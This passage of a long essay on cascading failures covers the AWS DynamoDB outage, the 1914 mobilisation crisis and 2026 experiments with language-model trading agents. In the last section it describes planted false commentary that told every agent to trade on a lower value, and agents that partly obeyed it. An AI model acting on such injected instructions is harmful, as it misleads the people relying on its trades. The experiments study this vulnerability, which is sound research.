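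That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, another applied a much newer list and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor had made its check long before, so it still put its old list into use, and the other Enactor deleted that list. DynamoDB now had no addresses, and its records were so inconsistent that no Enactor could repair them. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later said that three Enactors had been involved, according to a summary of his talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

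Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but many of AWS's server leases had expired during the outage. A management program uses these leases to keep track of physical servers and must renew them every few minutes. When it tried to renew them all, the work took so long that attempts expired before finishing, and it queued more attempts to replace them. These new attempts kept the backlog going even though the addresses were working again. From 4:14 engineers limited new work and restarted some of the machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28.

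Health checks caused the next failure. AWS removes machines that fail them so that customers' requests do not reach broken machines. New machines were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so AWS kept removing healthy parts of the system when they failed one check and restoring them when they passed the next. This overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered another automatic rule, which took working capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers switched off that rule, and the connection errors it had caused stopped. This was the closest thing in these four incidents to a test of whether removing one response ends the failure, although the delayed network settings were also catching up that morning.

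AWS gives the root cause as a "latent race condition", a software defect that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The defect lay in how the Enactors' work could overlap, much as the Mars Polar Lander's fault lay in the interaction between its legs and its software. The defect does not explain the whole incident, because it does not account for the failed lease renewals or the health checks that removed working machines. Almost twelve hours of disruption came after engineers had restored the addresses, though some of that time went on clearing ordinary backlogs. Unlike in the booksellers' case, one company had written all the rules and could have tested them together.

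### Owners, speed and similarity

| Incident | Owners of the rules | Speed | Similarity of the rules | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto crash | Many exchanges | About 30 minutes | Similar, and linked by shared prices | At least $19 billion of positions closed |
| Virginia, 2024 | A grid company and several data-centre owners | 16 seconds to the main loss | Similar counters, linked to a different reconnection rule | About 1,500 MW of demand, no serious harm |
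| Iberian blackout | Many generator owners | 32 seconds | Similar, with varying settings | About 2,000 MW of generation in the first three losses, then all power in mainland Spain and Portugal |
| AWS outage | One company | Sudden at first, then over several hours | Identical Enactors, later failures linked different rules | 14.5 hours of disruption |

When many owners use similar rules, one trigger can set off a large first wave of responses. Such similarities are fairly easy to find. A grid operator could ask each data centre how many voltage dips it tolerates and add up the demand that would disconnect at the third. Links between different rules are harder to spot. Predicting the 2024 incident required knowing both how the line reconnected and how the data centres counted dips.

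Having a single owner made it easier to intervene in the AWS outage, because the engineers had authority over every rule and hours to use it. It did not prevent the outage. In Spain, operators had half a minute and could not have told every generator owner to stay connected. Four incidents are too few to separate the effect of speed from that of ownership. Some victims owned none of the rules. *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* cites the internet-measurement company Ookla, which noted that even global services often depend on the Virginia region.

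### The incidents nobody investigates

ENTSO-E's expert panels investigate only incidents in the upper categories of a severity scale. The blackout was rated scale 3, which also met the threshold for a separate investigation by regional coordination centres (TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*). AWS promises a public summary when an issue has "broad and significant customer impact". These thresholds are a sensible use of investigators' time, but they mean that almost all the resulting reports describe failures.

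Suppose that generators disconnect to protect themselves 10,000 times, and two of those disconnections lead to blackouts. The risk per disconnection would be 0.02%. If generators had disconnected only ten times, with the same two blackouts, the risk would be 20%. The two incident reports would be the same in either case, naming disconnection as a cause, so we could not work out the risk from them alone.

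We also rarely see what the rules prevented, because people seldom write public reports when a generator avoids damage, a data centre keeps its computers running through a voltage dip, or an exchange closes a position before the customer's losses fall on the exchange. The NERC review of 2024 is a partial exception because the grid came through safely, but the event attracted attention for its unusual size. Even within a disaster, some protective responses may have done more good than harm. If the Spanish generators had stayed connected, some might have suffered damage that took far longer to repair than the grid took to restart.

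Garcia Seuma tried to correct for this by comparing seven crypto crashes with price falls of similar depth that did not turn into cascades. If a high loop gain warned of a crash, his estimates should have been clearly higher before the crashes than for the comparison falls. The estimate was above the comparison median in four of the seven crashes, and a combined test narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Part of the apparent warning also came from his method of estimating the gain, which tended to give higher values after any deep fall, whether or not a crash followed.

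## Documents from July 1914: mobilisation plans and the decisions for war

Like the crypto crashes, the outbreak of war in 1914 can be compared with near misses. According to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, Europe's great powers usually settled their crises through conferences and mediation, even while smaller states fought. In November 1912, during a war in the Balkans, the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, pressed for military measures that the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, thought might well lead to war. Kokovtsov objected, and Russia held back. Kokovtsov had lost his post by July 1914, when Russia began preparing for war in another Balkan crisis. Within a fortnight, five great powers were fighting.

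On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible and, with a promise of German support, sent it an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. Britain was on friendly terms with both, in a grouping called the Entente, but had not promised to fight.

Historians agree on most of what happened next, but they have argued for a century about whether the governments' military plans triggered one another or somebody wanted the war. In *New Light on 1914* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues still disagree about whether Germany chose to fight or was largely reacting to Russian preparations.

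### What each plan required

The continental powers kept only part of their armies in uniform. A state could multiply its army's strength in about two weeks by calling up reserves, so the first to finish would briefly have a large advantage.

Russia needed longer to mobilise because its reservists had to travel great distances on a sparse railway network. Its general staff had a plan for mobilising against Germany and Austria-Hungary together, but none for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. When the government announced such a partial mobilisation on 28 July, the generals warned that they would have to improvise it and that it would disrupt the railway timetables for any later mobilisation against Germany. Once assembled, though, the Russian army could wait inside its own borders.

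France's Plan XVII gathered the army near the German frontier. Joseph Joffre, the chief of the general staff, later described it as a plan for concentrating his forces, along with a determination to attack with all of them. The plan set no date for an attack, so France could also mobilise and wait.

Germany expected that any war with Russia would bring in France. Under its plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, most of the army would march west through Belgium and Luxembourg, defeat France before Russia was ready, and then turn east. Suppose that Germany needed 40 days to do this and Russia needed 40 days to prepare a full-scale attack. If both started together, the German army would return just in time. If Russia started five days earlier, eastern Germany would be almost undefended for five days. German generals therefore had reason to respond quickly to Russian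 preparations by attacking France.

The march west depended on Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled a vital railway junction. As Van Evera (1984) explains in *The Cult of the Offensive*, the Germans could capture its bridges and tunnels intact only by surprise. But German mobilisation would prompt Belgium to mobilise and reinforce Liège. Units of the German standing army therefore had to attack immediately after the mobilisation order, long before the reservists had assembled. The general staff kept this so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know, and the Kaiser may not have known either.

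### From 28 July to 4 August

Military preparations began before any declaration of war. On 24 and 25 July, Russian ministers decided to stand by Serbia even if it meant war, and approved secret measures to speed up a later mobilisation. Orders went out overnight. The French ambassador reported that the measures covered the districts of Warsaw, Vilna and St Petersburg, so they were not aimed only at Austria-Hungary. France also began secret preparations on 25 July. By the afternoon of 27 July, German intelligence officers had concluded that Russia's measures were under way.

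| Date | Measure | What prompted it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | Serbia's incomplete acceptance of the ultimatum, and a wish to forestall mediation | Emperor Franz Joseph, on his foreign minister's advice |
| 28 July | Russia announces partial mobilisation | Austria-Hungary's moves against Serbia | Foreign minister Sergei Sazonov, with the tsar's consent |
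| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilisation, after the tsar approves and withdraws a general one | Austria-Hungary's war on Serbia, then an appeal from the Kaiser | Tsar Nicholas II |
| 29 July | Britain warns Germany that it would probably join a continental war | The growing danger of such a war | Foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey |
| 30 July, 3 a.m. | Germany presses Austria-Hungary to negotiate | Russia's partial mobilisation and Britain's warning | Bethmann Hollweg |
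| 30 July | France keeps its troops ten kilometres from the German frontier | Fear of a border incident and a wish for British support | The French cabinet |
| 30 July, 6 p.m. | Russia orders general mobilisation | Fear of falling behind Germany | The tsar, urged on by Sazonov and the generals |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilisation | Russia's partial mobilisation and German urging | Franz Joseph |
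| 31 July | Germany begins preliminary mobilisation and sends ultimatums to Russia and France | Russia's general mobilisation | The Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg |
| 1 August | France orders mobilisation | German preparations | The French cabinet |
| 1 August | Germany orders mobilisation and declares war on Russia | Russia's refusal to stop mobilising | The Kaiser |
| 2 August | Germany demands passage through Belgium | Germany's own plan | The Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg, using the general staff's draft |
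| 3 August | Belgium refuses, and Germany declares war on France | The German demand, then Germany's own plan | King Albert and his ministers, then the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war | Germany's own plan, then the invasion | The Kaiser, then the British cabinet |

Someone with authority approved each measure in the table. The historian Holger Herwig complains that scholars readily accept impersonal forces as causes but treat the outlooks and whims of rulers as "small" factors, and his own collection of essays on the war takes the opposite approach. But most of the decisions in the table were also responses to someone else's decisions, and from 2 August several German steps came directly from the general staff's plan.

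Leaders in 1914 had far more time than traders had in 2010. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11:45 the next morning and began preliminary mobilisation at 1 p.m., nineteen hours after the Russian order. Van Evera calculates that a state could have gained at most two to four days by mobilising first rather than second.

### The case that the plans took over

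The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave this view its best-known name in *War by Timetable* (1969). He held that governments mobilised as a threat and that their railway timetables turned the threats into a war. *Russian War Guilt*, in the Claremont Review of Books, describes his 1954 book as perhaps the most influential account of this kind. In *The Guns of August* (1962), the popular historian Barbara Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Schelling, whose model of mutual fear relies on the advantage of striking first, also treated that advantage as important in 1914.

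Mobilisation timetables took effect only when governments decided to mobilise. Van Evera argues that Europe's leaders did so because they greatly overestimated the power of attack, and so believed that a small delay could lose a war. Joffre warned his government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost France ten to twelve miles of territory. Nikolai Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff, told Sazonov that Russia might lose the war before it had drawn its sword. On 30 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise, saying that every hour of delay gave Russia a lead.

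Some of the reasoning behind this faith in attack was poor. The French general Ferdinand Foch imagined 2,000 men attacking 1,000. If every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more, so Foch concluded that better guns help the attacker. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and Foch ignored the fact that defenders can take cover while attackers are in the open. Machine guns and barbed wire had in fact made defence much stronger.

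Leaders also thought that an enemy could prepare in secret. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilised troops in Galicia, near the Russian border, and the Russian army was horrified to discover that its intelligence service had missed the mobilisation. During the July crisis, a telegram from the French ambassador in Berlin convinced Joffre that Germany had been preparing secretly for at least seven days. According to Van Evera, French and Russian officials exaggerated the German preparations they detected, and their own further measures then helped push Germany towards mobilising. In this feedback loop, the officials' fear played the part that faulty radar plays in Schelling's warning systems.

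Sazonov made the opposite mistake about Russia's own measures. He wanted to begin general mobilisation without a public announcement and seems to have believed Germany would not learn of it immediately. On the morning of 31 July, the German ambassador walked into the Russian foreign ministry carrying one of the red posters that called up reservists. The historian Luigi Albertini, whose account Van Evera uses, thought Sazonov might have been less willing to mobilise if he had expected the posters.

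On this reading, the main fault was that the generals underestimated the strength of defence. If they had understood it, they could have let an opponent mobilise first without fearing defeat. Britain would also have found it easier to restrain Russia. Grey later wrote that he could not ask Russia to delay mobilising because he did not think it unreasonable to mobilise. Russia's plans were offensive, so he had no purely defensive measure to suggest instead.

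Parts of this account are open to doubt because Moltke and some of his staff were not confident of a quick victory. Trachtenberg cites the historian Stig Förster, who found general staff analyses that called the destruction of the French army "absolutely unachievable". Moltke feared a long war that would exhaust Germany even if it won. A general who doubts his plan may be more afraid of delay because he has no margin to spare, but that fear does not come from a belief in easy victory.

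Governments also gave up the initiative when it suited them. Russia openly announced its partial mobilisation, and Germany warned Russia and France before taking several of its own measures. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, seemed content at one point for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia, because Germany would still finish first. By Joffre's figures, France would have lost between 20 and 48 miles of territory by delaying two to four days, a serious loss but not certain defeat. Van Evera himself concludes only that fear of moving second contributed to the war "in some modest measure".

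### The case that leaders chose war

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and *War of Illusions* (1969) that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. In his account, German leaders thought it better to fight soon than later. They waited for Russia to mobilise so that it would look like the aggressor, which would unite the German public and might keep Britain neutral. On this view, Germany would have gone to war even if Russia had not mobilised.

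Plenty of evidence shows that German leaders thought about war this way. In December 1912 Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable, and "the sooner the better". Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards Germany, and German officers expected to lose their chance of winning by about 1917. On 18 July 1914 the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany should not avoid the conflict if it came.

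Jagow also recalled that Moltke had proposed in May 1914 that Germany should provoke a war. That memory is less reliable, because Jagow recorded it after the defeat, when Moltke was dead and convenient to blame. In February 1918 Bethmann Hollweg privately told a politician that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive. His admission is better evidence because it counted against him.

Fischer's most famous document, the September Programme, set out annexations and other gains that Germany might demand after a victory. But it dates from September 1914, after the fighting had begun. Governments often enlarge their aims during a war, so the programme is weak evidence of what Germany wanted in July. Germany had also made few economic preparations for a long war, and even its military arrangements with Austria-Hungary were loose. At the last minute Moltke asked the Austrians to concentrate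 on Russia, and they refused to give up their simultaneous attack on Serbia. A government that had carefully planned this war would probably have settled its ally's role earlier.

Trachtenberg mainly criticises Fischer for leaving out Russia's secret measures of late July. Without them, the German generals' demands for action look like eagerness to attack. In 1976 the historian Ulrich Trumpener showed how much the generals learned about those measures from their own intelligence reports. Moltke complained on 28 July that Germany's position was worsening from day to day because its likely enemies were preparing. He may have wanted a war and also been frightened by what Russia was doing.

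Trachtenberg also finds attitudes like Germany's on the opposing side. Stefan Schmidt's 2009 study of French policy includes a report by the Russian military attaché of "unconcealed joy" among the French general staff on 30 July. Edouard de Castelnau, one of France's highest-ranking generals, told the government that France would never find a better strategic opportunity, though he privately thought another year's preparation would help. On 6 August, after the war had begun, President Raymond Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation, because a peace without a French victory would leave Germany as strong as ever.

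Trachtenberg's two respondents think these parallels are superficial. Dale Copeland argues that France and Russia preferred the existing order to war, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. If so, the exact sequence of mobilisations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker points out that French and Russian talk of preventive war came mostly from soldiers, who had much less power there than in Germany. In a separate essay, Schuker (2014) doubts that nations often stumble into wars on which their survival depends. Poincaré's fear of mediation dates from three days after Germany declared war on France, so it is better evidence of how he wanted the war to end than of whether he wanted it to start.

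### Knowing the danger and acting anyway

In an earlier article, *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Trachtenberg attacked the idea that politicians had lost control to their generals. He argued that the politicians understood what mobilisation would probably lead to and chose with that in mind. Germany had told Russia on 29 July that even a partial Russian mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise. The Russians also knew that the Schlieffen Plan depended on speed. A Russian military document from 1912 recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army prepared.

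This is strong evidence against Tuchman's picture of leaders forced into war by railway schedules, but weaker evidence against the view that the powers' decisions interacted to produce war. Like the lender who demands more margin knowing that this will deepen a fall, a minister who believes that war is coming has a reason to mobilise first, even though mobilising makes war more likely. Yanushkevich later explained that Russia had mobilised against Germany because the general staff "knew that war was inevitable". Germans who thought war with Russia inevitable could have given the same reason.

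By 2017 Trachtenberg had a more mixed view of the argument that Russian mobilisation cut short a negotiation that could have succeeded. He calls it "largely correct", but adds that the negotiation had only become serious because of the military threat. For most of July, no government paid much attention to what a settlement might look like. After Russia's partial mobilisation, Bethmann Hollweg told Austria-Hungary to accept one, but the military preparations also left governments less time to negotiate.

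One view, between accident and design, is that Germany took a deliberate risk and lost. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, bases this view on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg's assistant. Bethmann Hollweg feared Russia's growing power and backed an Austrian war against Serbia, hoping it would stay local. He knew it might turn into a war with Russia and France, and accepted the danger because the crisis might also split the Entente. Riezler's formula was to act quickly, present the other powers with the result, and then be friendly to them.

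The gamble depended on Russia backing down. On 18 July Arthur Zimmermann, a senior official at the German foreign office, was counting on Russia's habit of bluffing. At 3 a.m. on 30 July Bethmann Hollweg telegraphed Vienna that Germany would not let its ally drag it into a world war, which suggests that he had begun to see the mistake. If he had wanted a continental war from the start, he had little reason to press for a settlement just as the war was coming within reach, though a sceptic could say that he was preparing his excuses.

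It is less clear why Bethmann Hollweg changed his mind. Trachtenberg emphasises the news of Russia's partial mobilisation, while Van Evera thinks that German leaders drew back because they had failed to secure British neutrality. Bethmann Hollweg learned of both on the same day, so the timing of his telegram fits either explanation. If Britain was the main reason, he may still have been willing to fight France and Russia if Britain stayed out.

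Several governments were taking risks at the same time, and the risks accumulated. If four decisions in the crisis had each carried a 20% chance of causing a general war, the chance of avoiding war would have been 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the chance of war about 59%. Each government might have thought its own 20% acceptable, although none would have accepted 59%. The real risks were probably not independent, because each step left the other governments less room to back down. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare classify the calculated-risk view as a form of inadvertent war, but a government that accepts a known risk of disaster is also partly choosing it.

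### The tsar changes his mind twice

On the evening of 29 July, Russian officers were preparing to telegraph the order for general mobilisation, which Tsar Nicholas II had approved. Nicholas then received a telegram from his cousin the Kaiser, who was trying to mediate and warned him against military measures. Nicholas cancelled the order. The cancellation reached General Sergei Dobrorolsky, the head of the army's mobilisation section, at the telegraph office, and the army sent out orders for partial mobilisation instead.

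While Dobrorolsky was at the telegraph office that evening, a single message from the Kaiser stopped the largest mobilisation in Europe a few minutes before it began, against the advice of the generals. This suggests that the war was not yet decided, though Dobrorolsky wrote nine years later that it had been since 24 July and that the diplomats' telegrams were only staging.

The next day Sazonov and the generals pressed the tsar to change his mind again. Alexander Krivoshein, the agriculture minister, told Sazonov that further delay would certainly lead to catastrophe. The generals insisted that partial mobilisation would make a general one impossible for some time. On the afternoon of 30 July the tsar gave way, and this time the telegrams went out. 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power* says that Nicholas deferred to his generals in 1914, which is true of 30 July but not of the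 evening before.

The plan did narrow the tsar's options. With a workable plan for partial mobilisation, he could have threatened Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany as directly. But Van Evera thinks that Russian officers probably avoided preparing one because they considered it dangerous and feared that civilians might use it. He also cites suggestions that they exaggerated the practical difficulties when they advised ministers. If he is right, the generals had limited the tsar's choices in advance and used the timetable partly to win the argument over mobilisation.

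A ready-made Russian plan for partial mobilisation might not have prevented war. Jagow told foreign ambassadors on 27 July that Germany would not mobilise if Russia did so only against Austria-Hungary, but two days later he said that it would have to. Van Evera believes Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilisation, before it knew about the general one. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's telegram to Vienna that same night makes this hard to believe of him, but it may be true of Moltke.

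### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

The Kaiser signed the order for German mobilisation on the afternoon of 1 August. Shortly afterwards he received a telegram from his ambassador in London, who thought Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and proposed to send the whole army against Russia. In Tuchman's account, Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of millions of men, and that if the Kaiser insisted, he would have "a disorganized mob of armed men with no arrangements for supply".

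This episode supports Taylor and Tuchman's argument better than any other. The Kaiser wanted a smaller war, and Moltke told him that the plan allowed only a larger one. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a large eastern deployment, so Moltke had no alternative ready. As in Russia, the limited option was missing because officers had thought it unwise. The German officers expected France to attack as soon as Germany turned east.

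The Kaiser did interrupt the plan. He ordered troops not to enter Luxembourg, although Moltke protested and a small detachment had already crossed the border. The army waited several hours. Late that evening, a message from London made clear that there was no British offer, and the Kaiser told Moltke to go ahead because the diplomatic opportunity was gone. We do not know whether he would have held firm if the offer had been real.

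Moltke may also have overstated the difficulty of turning the army east. Van Evera notes that many writers, including Tuchman, think German soldiers exaggerated it. The fullest account of the conversation is Moltke's own, which he wrote after losing his post that autumn. He had good reason to portray himself as defending a sound plan against an ignorant ruler, although others who were in the palace confirm that the argument took place.

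The episode also came too late to decide whether there would be a war. Germany declared war on Russia the same evening, regardless of what happened in the west. The German plan mattered more for how far the war would spread. Van Evera argues that a flexible plan for fighting in the east alone might have confined the war to Eastern Europe. But France would have had to stay out while its ally Russia fought Germany, which seems unlikely given what French generals were saying in July.

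### France's ten-kilometre withdrawal

On 30 July the French cabinet ordered its frontier troops to stay about ten kilometres from the German border. Ministers wanted to prevent a patrol from starting the war by accident and to show Britain that France was not the aggressor. Joffre disliked the order but obeyed it, and the government kept it in force until 2 August, the day after it ordered mobilisation.

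By Joffre's own figures, giving up six miles was equivalent to calling up the reserves about half a day late. The French army believed in attack as strongly as any in Europe, yet the cabinet accepted this disadvantage for political reasons. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that civilians had lost control of decisions because of the fear of losing hours.

French ministers ordered the withdrawal partly to let the Germans put themselves in the wrong, according to notes of the cabinet meeting on 30 July. On the same day, France advised Russia to claim that it was slowing its military preparations while continuing with them. Poincaré later recorded that his ministers greeted Germany's declaration of war with great satisfaction. A government would have ordered the withdrawal whether it expected war and wanted British help or hoped to avoid war.

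The withdrawal had no effect on Germany's decision to attack, because the Schlieffen Plan required an attack on France once Germany was at war with Russia, wherever French troops stood. German preparations could still set off French ones. In that respect the last days of the crisis were more like the one-way chain from power line to data centres in Virginia in 2024 than the booksellers' loop.

### What the documents can settle

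Germany was the only power whose plan made mobilisation nearly the same as war. Special units were to attack Belgium and Luxembourg as soon as the order came. On 31 July the tsar promised the Kaiser that Russian troops would take no provocative action while talks with Austria-Hungary continued, and Russia's plan allowed him to keep that promise. France mobilised on 1 August and waited for Germany to declare war. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel with Serbia had started the crisis, declared war on Russia only on 6 August, five days after Germany had.

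This does not by itself make Germany solely responsible. Russia had been warned how Germany would respond, and a party that sets off a known automatic response shares some responsibility for the result. But the German plan was what turned preparation into fighting. If Germany had been able to mobilise and wait, as its neighbours could, the diplomats would have had more time. Whether they would have used it well depends on whether Germany wanted a settlement, which is unclear from the documents.

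Many German military records burned when Allied bombers hit the army archive in Potsdam in 1945, so historians know the war plans partly from fragments and later summaries. Riezler's diary, the main source for the calculated-risk view, is controversial because his entries for July 1914 are on loose sheets and may not all date from that month. Levy and Vasquez point out in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that governments published their documents selectively, which politicised the debate from early on. Trachtenberg describes how French historians wanted to print a 1913 report from Belgrade in which a Serbian minister looked forward to war with Austria-Hungary, but the foreign ministry objected and the foreign minister had it left out.

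Surviving documents can also mislead. Sukhomlinov argued for a tough line in government meetings during the crisis, but privately made sure Sazonov knew how weak Russia was. Someone who read only the official record would take him for a confident supporter of war. Generals had as much reason as politicians to present their choices as forced, especially once the war had gone badly.

A further problem with using 1914 to test theories of escalation, according to Levy and Vasquez, is that the crisis helped to inspire many of them, and a theory will naturally fit the case that suggested it. The crisis also influenced later leaders. The National Interest's *The Great War* considers Tuchman's timetable explanation mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* observes that each scholarly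 consensus on the causes of the war over the past century has proved short-lived.

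## Experiments with AI systems in simulated markets and crises

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis with one participant changed, which they cannot do with the July crisis. In 2026 several teams built simulated markets and crises in which language models played the traders or the heads of government. The teams were studying forms of what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, one of the seven risk factors in their report on multi-agent risks. The category covers feedback loops, cycles, chaotic behaviour and sudden jumps from one pattern to another.

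Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that better models may make a market less stable because they behave more alike.

### Why adding traders may not average out their errors

Ross and colleagues split each trade into a corrective part and a residual. Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100, and a model usually buys 1.5 shares for every dollar of the gap. We would expect it to buy 30 shares. These are the corrective part, because buying them pushes the price towards the true value. If the model buys 36, the other six are the residual, which might reflect a recent price trend, the model's remaining cash or the news.

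If the traders' residuals are unrelated, one trader's extra purchase tends to cancel another's extra sale. Suppose there are N traders whose residuals average zero and each have variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. Let ρ be the correlation between any two traders' residuals, which is zero if they are unrelated and one if they always move together. The variance of the average residual is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

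variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues call the second term a floor. They measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. With these figures, the formula gives:

| Number of traders | Variance if residuals were unrelated | Variance with a correlation of 0.48 |
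|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.0100 |

Variance is a squared measure, so the typical size of the average residual falls by only about 31%, however many traders join.

To get these figures, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and compared the residuals of all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability had more strongly correlated residuals. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference, and the researchers conclude that buying models from several companies would not remove the main cause of the correlation.

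That conclusion rests on little data. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. The 21 pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could account for much of the trend.

A residual that models share may not be a mistake, and Ross and colleagues accept that residuals can be well reasoned. They calculated the corrective part from the gap between price and value alone, so two good models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's warning would show a correlated residual. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's randomness, so the correlation between individual trades is probably lower than the one they report.

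### When every agent reads the same false commentary

The team then built a market in a single share. Each run used copies of one model alongside noise traders, programs that buy and sell at random. The share's true value began at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. The agents could see recent prices, their own cash and shares, and an imprecise signal of the true value.

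With this information, the agents steadily reduced the tracking error, the average gap between the price and the true value, as they replaced noise traders. When only agents traded, the error was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap. The agents' similarity helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

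In another version, every agent received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the signal overstated the share's value by 25% to 30% and telling the agents to trade on the lower figure. With only agents trading, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the comments were mixed and harmless, all three models' orders did so 100% of the time.

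Much of this result follows from the instruction. An agent that obeys it will value a share worth $120 at $84 to $90. If every trader does this, the price can be more than $30 too low without any feedback loop. An agent that believes the share is worth $87 has no reason to keep selling once the price reaches $87. The agents' responses were correlated because they had all read the same thing, much as the data centres in Virginia in 2024 all counted the same voltage dips.

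The market also contained nobody who could profit from the agents' mistake. Real investors who knew that the share was worth $120 would gladly buy it at $90, and enough of them would limit the fall. Ross and colleagues list the use of a single share and the lack of strategic adaptation among their limitations. They ran each version of the market with false commentary only three times, and the version with accurate commentary five times.

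The market experiment also did not test whether better models make markets riskier by behaving alike. Each market used copies of one model, so the results did not depend on the correlation between different models, which the team had measured earlier. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, made the most wrong-way trades by following the false commentary. This is suggestive, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and obedience to instructions could explain their ranking as well as similarity could.

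### Agents that sell because the price has fallen

A feedback loop appears only if the agents' trades can change what they respond to. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) count 80 trading systems whose builders tested them in backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live markets. Backtests replay historical prices, which the agent's trades cannot move, so even a thorough backtest will miss such a loop.

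In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first asked three models what to do with 300 shares in a range of situations. When the price had fallen but there was no news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash usually sold after a steep fall if its holding had already lost 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold. Wang and Saxena then filled a simulated market with hundreds of simple agents that bought and sold with the same probabilities as the models. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. The share was always worth $100, and other traders bought it when its price fell below that.

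One of the shocks was a large sale that, without any agents, lowered the price by 9.2%, similar to the 2010 crash. The figures below come from agents that copied DeepSeek. The last column uses the earlier formula, in which a loop gain of g multiplies a fall by 1/(1 − g).

| Number of agents | Average deepest fall | Implied loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 0 |
| 200 | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 400 | 17.3% | 0.47 |
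| 800 | 23.7% | 0.61 |

These gains are rough because the formula assumes that the price settles, whereas this price recovered. Still, the experiment provides a comparison that was missing for the real crashes, because the shock was the same in every row and only the agents' responses differed. Agents that copied Luna added nothing to the fall because they did not respond to prices. The extra fall in the DeepSeek market therefore came from interaction between agents.

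The agents could also turn a small disturbance into a crash. A slower sale, which lowered the price by 2.6% on its own, led to a fall of at least 5% in 94% of the runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. In the larger crash, the owners of 400 such agents ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

In the larger crash, the average deepest fall rose from 17.3% to 35.9% when the 400 agents made a decision every minute instead of every four, because the other traders had less time to buy what the agents had sold before the next sales arrived. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, the deepest fall was 13.3%. Perrow's point about tight coupling applies here, since the same rule did more damage when there was less time between rounds.

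The worst result came when Wang and Saxena gave each agent a stop-loss order, a rule that needs no language model and sells automatically once a loss reaches 3%. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and after 400 of 450 shocks, the price fell by more than half. The danger in this market came from many investors having the same limit, regardless of who or what had chosen it.

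Wang and Saxena also posted a fake headline about an official investigation into the company. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6%, almost regardless of which model the agents copied. Luna responded to the headline but not to falling prices, yet its result was similar to DeepSeek's, so almost all of the fall must have come from agents reacting to the same news rather than to one another. This resembles the effect of the false commentary in the Ross experiment, whereas the large sale set off a real feedback loop.

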